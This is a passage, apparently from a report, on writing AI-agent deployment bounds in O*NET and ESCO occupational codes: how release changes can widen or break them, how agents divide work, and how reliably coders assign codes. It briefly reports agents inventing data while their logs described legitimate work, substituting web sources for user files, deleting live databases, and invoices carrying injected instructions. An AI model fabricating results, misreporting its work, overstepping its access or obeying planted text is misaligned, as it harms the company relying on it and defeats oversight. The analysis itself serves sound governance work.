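O*NET changes most often. According to O*NET, its last four releases came out in December 2025 (30.1), February 2026 (30.2), May 2026 (30.3) and August 2026 (31.0). O*NET (2026) reports that the Center updated an average of 843 occupations a year between 2017 and 2025, which is most of the 923 that have data, but this count includes occupations with a new job title or a new score for vocational interests. In release 30.2, the Center updated 886 occupations without changing any task statements.

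New task ratings come with the main release each August. The release notes from O*NET and O*NET show how many occupations received them.

| Release | Date | Occupations with new task ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | August 2020 | 100 |
| 26.0 | August 2021 | 100 |
| 27.0 | August 2022 | 80 |
| 28.0 | August 2023 | 90 |
| 29.0 | August 2024 | 80 |
| 30.0 | August 2025 | 78 |
| 31.0 | August 2026 | 205 |

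The average from 2020 to 2025 was 88 occupations a year. At that pace the Center would need more than ten years to get through all 923, and at the 2026 pace it would need four and a half.

The task list grew only slightly, from 18,796 statements in release 29.2 (February 2025) to 18,838 in release 31.0. The total can stay the same even when the list changes. According to O*NET, it was still 18,796 in release 30.3, although the Center had revised one occupation's task list in release 30.1.

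The list of detailed work activities (DWAs) has changed even less. It grew from 2,067 entries in release 24.1 (November 2019) to 2,087 in release 30.2. O*NET's *Appendix 5. Historical Summary of Database Content Changes* records no edits to the list between release 26.0 (August 2021) and release 30.1, and the total was still 2,087 in release 31.0. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Center has apparently added no DWAs since language models came into wide use.

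The European Commission publishes major versions of ESCO every few years, such as 1.1 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2024, and minor versions in between. Minor versions neither add nor remove entries, but they can still affect a bound. For version 1.2.1 of December 2025, the Commission revised the links between occupations and skills where an occupation had too many, according to its *ESCO v1.2.1 is live!*. Such an update might change what is allowed by a bound that permits "all the essential skills of an accountant", but it would not affect a bound that lists its ESCO skills one by one.

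ISCO-08 has stayed in place for 18 years. The ILO timed it for use in the 2010 round of censuses, as the UN Statistical Commission (2008) explained, and the next revision is meant for the 2030 round. The ILO will present that revision to an international conference of labour statisticians in 2028, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Summary of Discussions* (2024). The revision was still in progress in November 2025, and the UN Statistics Division's *UNCEISC meeting 2025* (2025) lists an ILO update on it.

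O*NET bases its occupation codes on the US government's Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which is due for revision in 2028. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics page *2028 SOC Revision*, the government asked for public comments in June 2024 and plans to announce the final structure in 2027. It must first publish a notice with the committee's recommendations, which still has no date. After the previous revision, in 2018, O*NET didn't adopt the new codes until release 25.1, in November 2020. If it takes as long again, O*NET will keep its present occupation codes until about 2030.

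### How a new task enters O*NET

Most new tasks start with a suggestion from a worker who answers the Center's survey. According to *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O\*NET Database* (Lewis, Gregory and Morris, 2025), analysts look once a year for suggestions that several people agree on and combine them into one statement, which goes into the emerging tasks file. The next time the Center surveys that occupation, respondents rate the new statement along with the old ones. It stays if at least 25% of them consider it relevant.

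A task suggested in one survey therefore can't be confirmed until the next survey of the same occupation. If the Center surveyed occupations in strict rotation, that would be about ten years later at the pace of 2020 to 2025. A task that workers began doing just after a survey would take about twenty years to confirm, because it couldn't be suggested until the next survey or confirmed until the one after. Analysts can shorten the delay before a task is suggested by drawing on other sources.

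The emerging tasks file also changes slowly. O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* lists 328 entries for release 30.3, with no changes since release 30.0 nine months earlier. Release 31.0 has ten more entries. Since the Center updated the entries for 49 occupations in that release, it probably removed many old entries as it added new ones.

### The drone study

Lewis and colleagues at the Center tried a faster method that starts from a technology. O*NET already had job titles such as "Drone Operator", but no task statements about using drones. For each of the 923 occupations, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the title and description and asked it to list further tasks, with a focus on new developments. This cost less than $40 in total.

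| Stage | Statements left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's suggestions | 9,366 |
| Screening for drone-related statements | 103 |
| Review by two occupational analysts | 62 |
| Review by drone specialists | 55 |

The analysts considered, among other things, whether people in the occupation were likely to do the task and whether an existing statement already covered it. The specialists were twelve people from a college training scheme run by the Federal Aviation Administration. They worked in four groups, each agreeing on ratings for 15 or 16 statements, and judged 56 of the 62 currently relevant. Lewis and colleagues dropped four statements that the groups had rated only "somewhat important" and postponed three that the groups expected to become relevant within five years. The remaining 55 (53 new statements and two revisions of old ones) went into release 29.3 in May 2025, each for a different occupation.

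The script that Lewis and colleagues print in their appendix was supposed to show GPT-4 all of an occupation's existing tasks, but it overwrites each task with the next, so the prompt contains only the last one. GPT-4 would then have had little information about which tasks the list already covered. This hardly matters for drones, because O*NET had no drone tasks to duplicate, but on a subject such as accounting software it would leave the analysts with far more duplicates to remove.

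The choice of specialists is a bigger weakness. People who teach drone operation know what a drone can do on a building site, but they may not know how many cost estimators use one. The usual survey will settle that later, and the Center will drop the task if fewer than a quarter of cost estimators consider it relevant.

The route was faster than waiting for two surveys, but still slow. Lewis and colleagues took their task lists from release 28.0, which was 21 months old when the new statements came out. They suggest using the method for other technologies, and the supervision of AI agents would be an obvious candidate.

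### Four kinds of change

If a company's program always reads the latest release of the classification, the effect of editing an entry depends on whether the company has permitted or excluded that entry.

| Change | If the bound permits the entry | If the bound excludes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| The Center drops a statement | The agent loses the work | The exclusion lapses, and a broader permission may let the work in |
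| The Center rewords a statement | The agent may gain or lose work | The exclusion may cover less or more |
| Analysts link a statement to a different DWA | A permitted DWA gains or loses a task | An excluded DWA gains or loses a task |
| The Center renames a code or field | The program finds no permission and stops the agent | The program finds no exclusion |

The largest recent case of dropped statements came with release 29.0. The Center raised the minimum share of respondents who must consider a statement relevant from 10% to 25%, though the work itself had not changed. Outside the 80 occupations that had new ratings anyway, the change affected 466 statements in 228 occupations, or about one statement in forty.

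Losing an exclusion is more dangerous than losing a permission. Suppose 15% of the people in an occupation release payments, and a company permits a DWA but excludes the statement beneath it that covers releasing payments. Once the Center drops that statement, the program has nothing left to exclude, and the permission for the DWA may cover releasing payments. A task may be rare because employers trust few people with it, so a rule that removes rare tasks can remove some that a company has good reason to forbid. The higher minimum also keeps a new task off the main list even after a fifth of an occupation has taken it up.

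Rewording a task statement is often harmless. In release 28.3 (May 2024), the Center revised statements for 39 occupations to update how they referred to people with disabilities, probably without changing the work described. But a revision proposed in the drone study would add drones to a statement for geodetic surveyors about measuring tracts of land with theodolites, satellite positioning and other equipment. A company might have permitted this task for an agent that only processes satellite positions. If the revision passes the next survey and keeps the old Task ID, the same permission will also cover flying a drone.

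A single verb can also matter. GPT-4's suggestion for transportation managers led to a draft that began "Coordinate the use of drones", but the entry in the emerging tasks file begins with "Direct", which suggests more authority over the drones.

Relinking is the hardest change to notice because the code and label in the bound stay the same. According to O*NET, release 31.0 has 24,087 links, 237 more than release 30.3, but only 42 more statements. The new statements would need five or six links each to explain the increase, and the average statement has 1.3, so analysts probably added many links to existing statements.

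In the invoice example, the agent can't cash cheques because the bound excludes executing transactions. If analysts removed the link between that activity and the bank teller's duty, the duty's only remaining code would be verifying financial data, which is permitted, and the bound would allow the agent to pay out money. Adding a link can instead improve the bound. If analysts linked the file clerk's duty of collecting cash to the transaction DWA, the exclusion would start to block that duty.

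Renaming doesn't change the work being described, but it can break the program. In release 30.3 the Center renamed the field "DWA ID" to "DWA Element ID" and introduced the present style of DWA code. The old codes contain capital letters and the new ones don't, so a program looking up an old code finds no match rather than mistaking it for a different activity. Under a bound that permits only DWAs, the agent then stops working and somebody investigates.

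A bound that mixes levels could fail less safely. The codes of the general work activities did not change in release 30.3. If a company had permitted "Processing Information" (4.A.2.a.2) and excluded several DWAs beneath it, the permission would still match after the update, but the exclusions would not. The program should therefore not run if any code in the bound, permitted or excluded, is missing from the release it reads.

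O*NET's codes can also change without a redesign. Because the code for a detailed work activity (DWA) begins with its parent's code, moving the DWA to another parent would give it a new code. ESCO's permanent web addresses avoid this problem.

### Citing, reviewing and translating

The simplest protection is to cite the release in the bound and have the program read a stored copy of it. None of the four changes can then affect the agent until somebody decides to move to a newer release. The US Department of Labor does something similar with wages. The Office of Foreign Labor Certification's *Technical Release Notes for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Update* (2026) specifies that the 2018 SOC codes apply from July 2026 to June 2027.

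Citing a release causes a problem when agents call each other. If one agent's bound uses release 30.2 and the other's uses 31.0, the same DWA has a different code in each, so a program looking for shared permissions will find none. A company whose agents work together should move all their bounds to a new release on the same day.

The company also has to review its bounds from time to time, or they will keep the old release's mistakes and gaps. A program can do most of the comparison. Write W_old(c) for the statements at or below code c in the release that the bound cites, and W_new(c) for those in the latest release. The reviewer needs two lists:

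- W_new(c) \ W_old(c) contains the statements that the code has gained.
- W_old(c) \ W_new(c) contains the statements that it has lost.

Statements added to a permitted code and statements removed from an excluded code deserve more attention, because either change may widen what the agent can do. The program should match statements by Task ID and also compare their wording, since a reworded statement might otherwise appear in neither the list of additions nor the list of removals.

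Some software already prompts people to do this for job analysis. LEAD's *Tasks*, a software manual page, describes a program that gives each imported O*NET task a version number. When new data arrive, the program flags every analysis that used the task so a person can decide whether to change it.

The amount of reading should be manageable. The verification DWA in the invoice example covers 17 occupations. The Center updated the DWA links of 22% of occupations for release 31.0, so a reviewer might expect changes in about four of the 17. The comparison would have found no changes for release 30.2. This work is easier with ESCO, because the Commission publishes a "delta file" of the concepts that changed in each version. O*NET's release notes mostly give counts of occupations, so a company has to compare the two releases itself.

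Migration tables, which match old codes to new ones, work well when categories are only renamed. The Center published one for the work activities with release 30.3. Such tables are less reliable when the publisher redraws the categories. In release 25.1, the Center added 62 occupations and changed the code, title or description of 345. For 53 occupations, it assembled the data from one or more older occupations. Where two old occupations have become one, a table can only turn permission for either into permission for both. If the Center has dropped a statement, the table has no new code for it.

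Users of O*NET codes have also needed time to switch. LinkUp, which sells data on job postings, told customers in *Updates to O\*NET Codes, Historical Delete Dates and Correcting Unmapped Location Values* that it would supply its daily file in both the old and new versions while they prepared. A company could similarly run its old and new bounds side by side for a few weeks, enforce only the old one, and record every action for which the two give different results.

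### Is slow change good or bad?

Slow change makes a bound easier to maintain. Somebody who chose DWAs in late 2021 would find the same number in the classification today, and could probably keep most of the bound after translating the codes. Slow change also limits what a bound can cover. AI agents came into ordinary business use during those five years, but an author who wants to permit work that arose with them still has to choose from activities that analysts wrote before that period.

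In June 2026 the Department of Labor asked the public how to modernise O*NET. Its notice (Federal Register, 2026) mentions timeliness, more detailed data and easier exchange with other systems. The National Career Development Association (NCDA, 2026) replied that O*NET should become more timely and expand its stable identifiers and crosswalks. It also wanted the Department to keep information from job advertisements and AI systems separate from survey-validated data, and to give the source, date and limitations of each item.

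Faster updates add new terms sooner, but more of those terms will have been checked by few workers and may be removed after the next survey. If each entry showed how the Center had validated it, a company could rely on the tested terms in its bounds and review the others more often. In the meantime, a company can keep its own short list of terms for new kinds of work, with its own identifiers and definitions, and replace an entry when O*NET adopts a suitable term.

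## Do agents divide work the way occupations do?

A company that limits an agent in job terms assumes that the agent divides work as an employee does. Job terms usually fit the way people divide work. For example, O\*NET puts matching order forms with invoices and recording the result in one sentence, which suits a bookkeeping clerk who usually does both. An agent might match a thousand invoices with a short program, leave the recording to a second agent, or do both as a small part of a much longer job. If the agent divides work differently from the clerk, a limit written in current, well-defined terms can still permit too much or too little.

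Estimates of how much of each task an agent could take over suggest that agents often divide work differently from occupations. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used several AI models to rate 18,796 O\*NET task statements. By these ratings, agents could do a substantial part of 47.6% of the tasks but could complete only 2.4% without a human step. The 2.4% figure may be too low, because the lower rating was used when the models' ratings tied, which happened for 32.5% of tasks. Still, if a typical task statement includes a part that a person has to do, permitting an agent to do the whole task also permits it to do that part.

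### People and agents on the same sixteen tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, which predates the study that matched agent benchmarks to O\*NET. They started with the 2,131 computer tasks that Shao and colleagues had selected from O\*NET, and picked five skills that many of those tasks require: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They then chose 16 tasks that use these skills, such as matching invoices, checking attendance records, drafting a job description and designing a company's landing page. They left out communication and decision-making because they wanted to study agents working alone, so the results provide little evidence about duties such as approving a budget.

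For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers through Upwork and let them use any software they liked. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings, each with screenshots and a log of actions.

It is hard to tell from a single click what someone is trying to do, so the team wrote software to group actions into steps. The software compared successive screenshots and marked a boundary where the picture changed sharply, for example when a worker moved from a browser to a code editor. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that belonged together and described the goal of each. This produced a tree with broad steps, such as creating a presentation, at the top and single clicks or commands at the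 bottom. To compare a person with an agent, a model matched the steps in their trees, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

At the top level of the tree, the agents worked much as people did. Wang and colleagues report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and that 99.8% of the shared steps came in the same order.

| Workers compared | Steps that matched |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
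| Two agents | 70.2% |
| A person and an agent, all pairs | 74.6% |
| A person who used no AI tools and an agent that reached the end of the task | 84.4% |
| One level down: an agent and a person who wrote programs | 34.9% |
| One level down: an agent and a person who did not | 7.1% |

Agents that reached the end of a task divided it into broad steps about as a second person would have. The match was closest for engineering, at 90.0%, and weakest for design, at 72.1%, which the team could not statistically distinguish from chance.

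At the next level of detail, most of the resemblance disappears, because the agents wrote programs where people used applications. The agents' rate of program use was 93.8%, and they wrote code even to make slides and logos. An agent would run a Python script to sort a table that a person might sort in Excel. To design the landing page, one agent wrote HTML and another drew an image with a Python library, while people used visual design tools.

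The close match at the top also calls for some caution, because part of the 83.0% may reflect the fact that people and agents had received the same instructions. The descriptions of agents' steps often just restated the user's instruction, even when the agent had done something else. One agent was described as writing a script to extract data from five receipts when it had made up five entries. A company that labels its agents' logs this way to check whether the agents stay within their bounds could make the same mistake and record invented entries as permitted work.

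The most worrying failure in the study was that agents made things up, but they had other problems too. When one agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports that the user had supplied, it searched the web and used copies of the reports it found there. Agents also made calculation errors in 37.5% of data analysis cases, struggled to convert files into formats such as Word and PowerPoint, and misread images. The agents' average success rate was 47.3%, compared with 84.6% for people.

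Those success rates are out of date, since the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025 and newer models are much more capable. The preference for programs may last longer, because programs have advantages besides compensating for agents' weak visual perception. A script can process 10,000 rows more quickly and reliably than a person editing them by hand, and on tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people.

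### Splitting statements into smaller units

If task statements are too coarse for agents, they can be broken up. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) does this for the whole of O\*NET, whose tasks it describes as "mostly compound descriptions of multiple activities in a job role". For example, it splits "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" into "Acquire supplies", "Distribute supplies" and "Store supplies". The split would help someone writing a bound on an agent, because a company might let the agent track what is in the storeroom without letting it buy anything.

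They call each of these verb-and-object pairs an atomic activity. A language model extracted 40,825 pairs from 20,950 O\*NET entries, which included tasks and the three levels of work activities. Only 15,989 of the pairs were distinct.

Cai and colleagues arranged the pairs using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A language model first chose the sense of each verb, so that "make" in "make event timing charts" would not be grouped with "make" in "make customers feel welcome". WordNet's links from specific verbs to general ones then supplied a draft hierarchy, which human editors revised with help from language models.

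| Kind of entry | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic activity | 1,113 | Select |
| Generic activity with a type of object | 1,551 | Select (Information) |
| Atomic activity | 15,989 | Select method |
| O\*NET entry | 20,950 | Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs |
| Total | 39,603 | |

The path from the most general activity, "Act", down to an O\*NET entry is six to 14 levels long, with a median of nine, whereas O\*NET has four levels.

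The new hierarchy comes closer than O\*NET's to the "is a type of" relation that ASAM recommended for driving conditions. Cai and colleagues deliberately distinguished between one activity being a type of another and two activities often happening together. O\*NET spreads inspection activities across three general work activities. For example, it puts "Disassemble equipment to inspect for deficiencies" under "Handling and Moving Objects". An author who wanted to exclude inspection would have to find all three places in O\*NET, but could use the single entry "Inspect" in the new hierarchy.

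Splitting a statement into verb-object pairs can also make a permission broader, because the pairs leave out the rest of the sentence. "Select method" covers both choosing a way to stain chromosomes and choosing a way to evaluate a data warehouse. If the same procedure turned the bookkeeping clerk's invoice duty into something like "match forms" and "record information", the second permission would no longer mention invoices and could cover any record, including a supplier's bank details.

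Cai and colleagues write that atomic activities are not "uniquely correct or irreducible", since people can usually divide an activity in several ways. Acquiring supplies might involve comparing prices, choosing a seller, placing an order and paying. These are parts of the activity, while acquiring office supplies is a kind of it. The hierarchy contains kinds, and the team leaves parts and their order to future work. An agent that plans a job divides it into parts, so even a tree nine levels deep would not show someone writing a bound which steps the agent will take.

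### What the user wants and what the AI does

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that the same conversation with an AI system can get very different O\*NET labels depending on whether they classify the user's work or the AI's. They analysed 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They coded each one twice to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs), once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. GPT-4o summarised the goal and the action separately, software ranked the activities by similarity to each summary, and GPT-4o then judged which applied.

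The average conversation had about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. In 40% of conversations, the two sides shared no activities. In 96%, more activities appeared on only one side than on both.

The difference in the number of labels nearly guarantees the 96% result. With three labels on one side and six on the other, two shared labels would still leave five unshared. The 40% is better evidence, although some of it may be noise. Tomlinson and colleagues say the boundaries between IWAs are unclear, so the model may sometimes have assigned neighbouring labels to the same work.

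Much of the difference is probably real, though, because a chatbot mostly talks. Common verbs on the AI's side were "provide", "explain", "teach", "assist" and "respond". Someone who wants to repair a machine gets an explanation, which is a different work activity from the repair.

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in February 2026, using nearly the same method on 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot. It found 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on the AI's. Both numbers are lower than in the earlier study, possibly in part because the team considered only the 20 most likely activities for each side. Users' goals leaned towards financial work, administration and gathering data, while the assistant's actions leaned towards advising, assisting and informing.

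Anyone who writes a bound in IWAs therefore has to decide whether the codes refer to the user's goal or the agent's action. Suppose an employee wants to pay a supplier. A chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent with access to the bank can send the money. The employee's goal has the same code in both cases, so a bound that permits the agent to serve that goal permits both the explanation and the payment. The difference between them matters more as agents gain access to more systems.

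A bound should therefore name the action, particularly when it forbids something. But an action alone can be too broad. Permission to "provide information" would let the invoice agent tell a supplier when to expect payment, and also let it tell a stranger which bank the supplier uses. The author can narrow a broad action by adding the goal as a condition, so that the agent may give suppliers information only to resolve a question about their own invoices.

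### One run crosses several occupations

Each O\*NET task statement belongs to one occupation, but a single request to an agent can involve the work of several. One task in the workflow comparison required people and agents to clean and analyse data on a company's shares, then prepare slides and a presentation script. In a large firm, an analyst might do the first half and somebody in communications the second.

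Requests are also getting bigger. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A single O\*NET task statement is unlikely to cover a full day's work, since O\*NET's survey respondents do some of the listed tasks hourly.

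The user's occupation is not a good guide to the work an agent does either. Johnston and colleagues found that engineering operations was the largest category of Codex use in most groups of job titles, both at OpenAI and at other organisations. Codex began as a programming tool, so the pattern may be weaker for other agents. But if a company limited its sales staff's agents to the tasks of sales representatives, it would apparently block much of what sales staff now use agents for.

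The author can add statements from more occupations, but a list of statements still doesn't show how the agent combines them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps: define a business question, find the data, build an analysis, draft a report and present the findings. The data scientist could ask an AI system only to draft the report, or to find the data, build the analysis and draft the report in one request. In the second case, the data scientist checks only the report, and nobody checks the data or the analysis separately. The paper calls this an AI chain.

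In their model, checking the report takes the same effort whether the AI did one step or three. A firm can therefore save money by adding a neighbouring step to the chain, even one that a person would do better in isolation. The cost is a higher chance that something goes wrong. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

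The data they examined fit this account. AI-executed steps came in consecutive blocks more often than chance would produce, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI when neighbouring steps did. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the team had a language model generate one. They also found the same pattern in a collection of business processes that practitioners had put in order.

In Demirer and colleagues' account, the size of a task depends partly on where a firm decides to check the work. A coded bound doesn't record where those checks happen. Two companies could permit the same three activities, and so have identical codes, while one checks the result of each activity and the other checks only the final report. The second company's agent could build a whole report on the wrong data before anybody looked.

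### One duty spread over several agents

An agent can also divide a duty that O\*NET treats as a single unit. Suppose the invoice agent splits a bookkeeping clerk's duty among three sub-agents that it directs. One reads invoices, another compares them with orders, and the third posts the results to the ledger.

If the author gives each sub-agent the code for the whole duty, the one that reads invoices is also allowed to post to the ledger. This is a needless risk, because that sub-agent is the most exposed to text from outside the company, and an invoice could contain instructions meant to mislead it. If the author instead gives each sub-agent a narrower code, such as one for searching files, the World Economic Forum's rule about shared permissions makes that code useless unless the invoice agent's bound also contains it. The author would then have to list every part of the work in advance,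 although the model may not decide how to split it until the job has started.

Organisations that employ people have a milder version of this problem. A manager who divides a duty between two clerks usually does so once, tells them, and leaves the arrangement in place for months, whereas a model can divide the same duty differently each time.

Statistics on how often agents divide duties among themselves are scarce. Johnston and colleagues report that 28.6% of users within OpenAI ran at least five Codex agents at once at some point during a week in June 2026. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran more than one at a time. These figures count separate threads, many of which may have been unrelated, so they are at best a rough sign of how often agents share duties.

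### Steps without an occupational name

Some intermediate steps that agents take have no good name in a classification of jobs. For example, the agents in the workflow comparison often installed software packages before starting work and checked that a file existed after creating it. The table shows steps an invoice agent might take and the nearest terms in O\*NET.

| Step | Nearest O\*NET term | Why it fits badly |
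|---|---|---|
| Install a package that reads PDF files | "Working with Computers" | It covers nearly everything a software agent does |
| Write and run a script that compares invoices with orders | "Write code to perform desired actions." | It puts no limit on what the code does |
| Request an order from the purchasing system | The activity for searching files, databases or reference materials | It also covers searching personnel files |
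| Start a sub-agent | "Direct the use of drones and autonomous vehicles" | It concerns machines that move goods |

These omissions are harmless for a human clerk, because opening a spreadsheet is too minor to mention and few clerks could write a program that altered every record in the ledger. An agent can alter every record as easily as it can add up a column, and both count as "running code".

Assigning codes to the steps anyway would make the bound worse. Under the "all" rule for work with several codes, an agent that compares invoices by running a script would need permission to write programs. Agents in the workflow comparison used programs for nearly everything, so almost every bound would have to include that permission, and the permission would no longer distinguish one agent from another.

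### Could a bound name only the outcome?

Perhaps a bound needs to name only the outcome, just as a manager asks a clerk to match invoices without listing the keystrokes. Permissions for individual tools could then govern the steps.

People who study agents already classify work this way. Johnston and colleagues classified Codex requests based on the result the user wanted "rather than on incidental tool use". People who set up agents seem to do something similar. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) compared O\*NET's task statements with about 888,000 skill files from GitHub. A skill file is a set of instructions for an agent. It starts with a short description of what it does, followed by the details of how to do it. Lee and colleagues argue that the descriptions are at the same level of abstraction as O\*NET's statements.

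This is a reasonable argument, but their method doesn't test it. It scores how similar each description is in meaning to each statement, even when one covers ten times as much work as the other. They also point out that one task may take several conversations with AI, and one conversation may include several tasks.

Naming the outcome is enough to tell staff what an agent is for or to compare deployments. People's and agents' broad steps match closely, which supports this use because it suggests that a duty such as matching invoices means roughly the same thing whoever performs it. Blocking harmful actions is harder, because the tool permissions have to restrict everything the agent might do before it reaches the outcome.

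Many of the tools agents use are too general to divide work the way occupations do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Some are narrow, such as a tool that only transfers one cryptocurrency. Others let an agent control a web browser or run any code it writes. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of use, and Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools. The study estimated use from downloads, so it does not show how often agents called each tool. A company that permits an outcome and a general-purpose tool has set few limits on the steps in between, because an agent that can run its own code can change anything that code can reach.

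Even a narrow tool can do damage on the way to a permitted outcome. Stein mentions deployed agents that deleted live databases by mistake. An invoice agent told to make the ledger agree with the invoices could do so by deleting every entry that doesn't match. This would produce the outcome the company asked for, and the agent would have used only its permission to edit the ledger.

Sometimes the outcome only looks right. The agent that invented figures for the bills produced the kind of spreadsheet the user wanted, and its task required it to be able to read images and write spreadsheets. The agent that fetched company reports from the web also used an ordinary tool. Those reports were public, so the substitution may only have wasted time. With a company's private accounts, the agent might have found figures for a different business, and its search terms might have disclosed something confidential.

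An author who names only the outcome therefore has to add a few conditions on how the agent reaches it. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to use only invoices and orders from the company's own systems, and to add ledger entries but never delete them. An employee might also have to check its matches before it posts them. Engineers can enforce all of these conditions without knowing how the agent will divide the work, as long as its tools, including any code it runs, give it no other access to the ledger.

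## Would two people give the same work the same code?

At least three people have to read the codes in a deployment bound. The author chooses them, the operator uses them to decide whether to give the agent a new job, and an auditor may later check whether the company kept to them. Suppose all three read the job description "Compare each supplier's monthly statement with the ledger and correct any differences." One might code it as "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data", another as "Maintain financial or account records", and the third might look under "Reconcile financial data". Even though they agree about what the job is, they disagree about whether the agent may do it if the bound permits only the first code.

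### Why agreement falls as codes get longer

Many surveys ask people to describe their jobs in their own words, and a trained coder then assigns each answer an ISCO code. To test the coders, researchers can have two of them code the same answers separately and count how often the codes match, either on the first digit or on all four.

Agreement between two coders can't rise as digits are added, because codes that match on all four digits must also match on the first. If two coders agreed on the first digit 95% of the time, and on each later digit 95% of the time when all the earlier digits matched, they would agree on the full four-digit code about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

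Using only the first digit of the code doesn't remove every hard choice. Someone who "does the accounts for a small building firm" could be a bookkeeper (3313) or a bookkeeping clerk (4311), and those codes differ in the first digit. By contrast, a coder who confuses an accounting clerk with a stock clerk still gets the first two digits right.

The percentage of matches can also look better than it is when one code is very common. Suppose two readers code 100 jobs from an accounts department, and each decides that 90 are checking and 10 are payments. They agree on 90 of the 100 jobs, which sounds good. But those 90 could consist of 85 checking jobs and only 5 payments, so that each reader has 5 payments that the other calls checking. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

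κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A company that tests its readers should therefore check agreement on the rare codes separately, since these may include the ones it most wants to forbid.

### How Anthropic codes conversations

Language models now do much of this coding. Studies of AI use typically match conversations to O\*NET's roughly 20,000 task statements or its 332 intermediate work activities, according to *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review written for the O\*NET programme. The best-documented example at the task level is the Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), coded one million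 conversations from a week in December 2024.

The full list of tasks was too long for the model to read at once, so the team arranged it as a tree. Software sorted statements with similar meanings into groups of about 40, and Claude proposed broader tasks to cover them. Claude then removed duplicates and placed each statement under the broader task that fitted best. The resulting tree differs from O\*NET's own hierarchy and has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O\*NET statements at the bottom.

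To code a conversation, Claude first judged whether it might involve an occupational task. If so, Claude chose the best of the 12 top-level tasks, then the best task beneath that one, and so on down to a single O\*NET statement. A wrong choice at the top is hard to correct later, because the right statement may no longer be among the options.

The team checked 150 conversations by hand.

| Level | Number of tasks | Labels the checkers found acceptable |
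|---|---|---|
| Top | 12 | 95.3% |
| Middle | 474 | 91.3% |
| O\*NET statement | 19,530 | 86% |

The model lost about 5% of the remaining cases at each step, much like the imaginary coders above. The checkers saw Claude's choice and decided whether it was acceptable, as in the 90-example check on agent benchmarks, so these figures do not measure how often two people would choose the same code. Several statements may be acceptable for one conversation, and two coders could choose different codes and both pass. If a bound permits only one of those codes, whether the work is allowed depends on which coder classified it.

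### Work that fits no task, or several

Handa and colleagues do not report what share of conversations matched no task, and their method could not have measured it well. They instructed Claude that it "MUST provide an option exactly as written" and gave it no way to answer that no task fitted. Any conversation that passed the first screening therefore received a task, however poor the match. They estimated that 23% of the conversations that passed were not for work.

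Later data do not settle the question either. In notes for the Index reproduced on Baselight, a website that republishes datasets, the label "not_classified" covers both data that Anthropic withheld for privacy and data it could not classify, so readers can't tell the two apart from the label.

Requiring a reader to pick a code is reasonable in a study of how people use AI, but it would undermine a restrictive bound. The bound protects the company only if the reader can conclude that no code fits. A reader who must always pick the nearest code will sometimes classify unfamiliar work as permitted.

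The opposite problem is work that fits several statements equally well. Handa and colleagues cite "Diagnose, troubleshoot, and resolve hardware, software, or other network system problems" and "Perform initial debugging procedures", which they consider functionally very similar. Anthropic's data for May 2026 contain more such pairs. The two occupations with the most use are document management specialists and librarians, and both have a task that involves searching electronic sources for information. Librarians also have a task for locating "unusual or unique information". A request to find an obscure report could plausibly go to any of these three tasks.

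Handa and colleagues also tried a second method, which gives some idea of how much near-duplicates matter. They sorted about 2.8 million conversations into clusters of similar requests, matched each cluster to a task, and compared how much use the two methods found for every task, occupation and broad occupational category. In the table, 1 would mean that the two methods produced the same pattern and 0 that their results were unrelated. The figures are the lowest the team found across clusters of different sizes.

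| Level | Correlation of usage shares | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational category | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupation | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Task | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The methods agree closely about broad categories but only weakly about tasks. Some of the difference may come from the samples rather than the coding, because the second sample covered different dates and included conversations unrelated to any occupation. Even so, a company should be wary of any single task code that a model assigns in this way.

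Longer sessions probably make the choice of code harder. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) notes that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running work by agents, and expects that classifying this work accurately "will remain a moving target". Anthropic still matches each conversation to a task, but also labels its main output as one of more than 30 kinds, such as documents, e-mail drafts and scripts. An output may be easier to recognise than a task, but it is less useful for limiting what an agent may do, since a "document" could be a summary of unpaid invoices or an instruction to pay them.

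### Three models and 23,850 ratings

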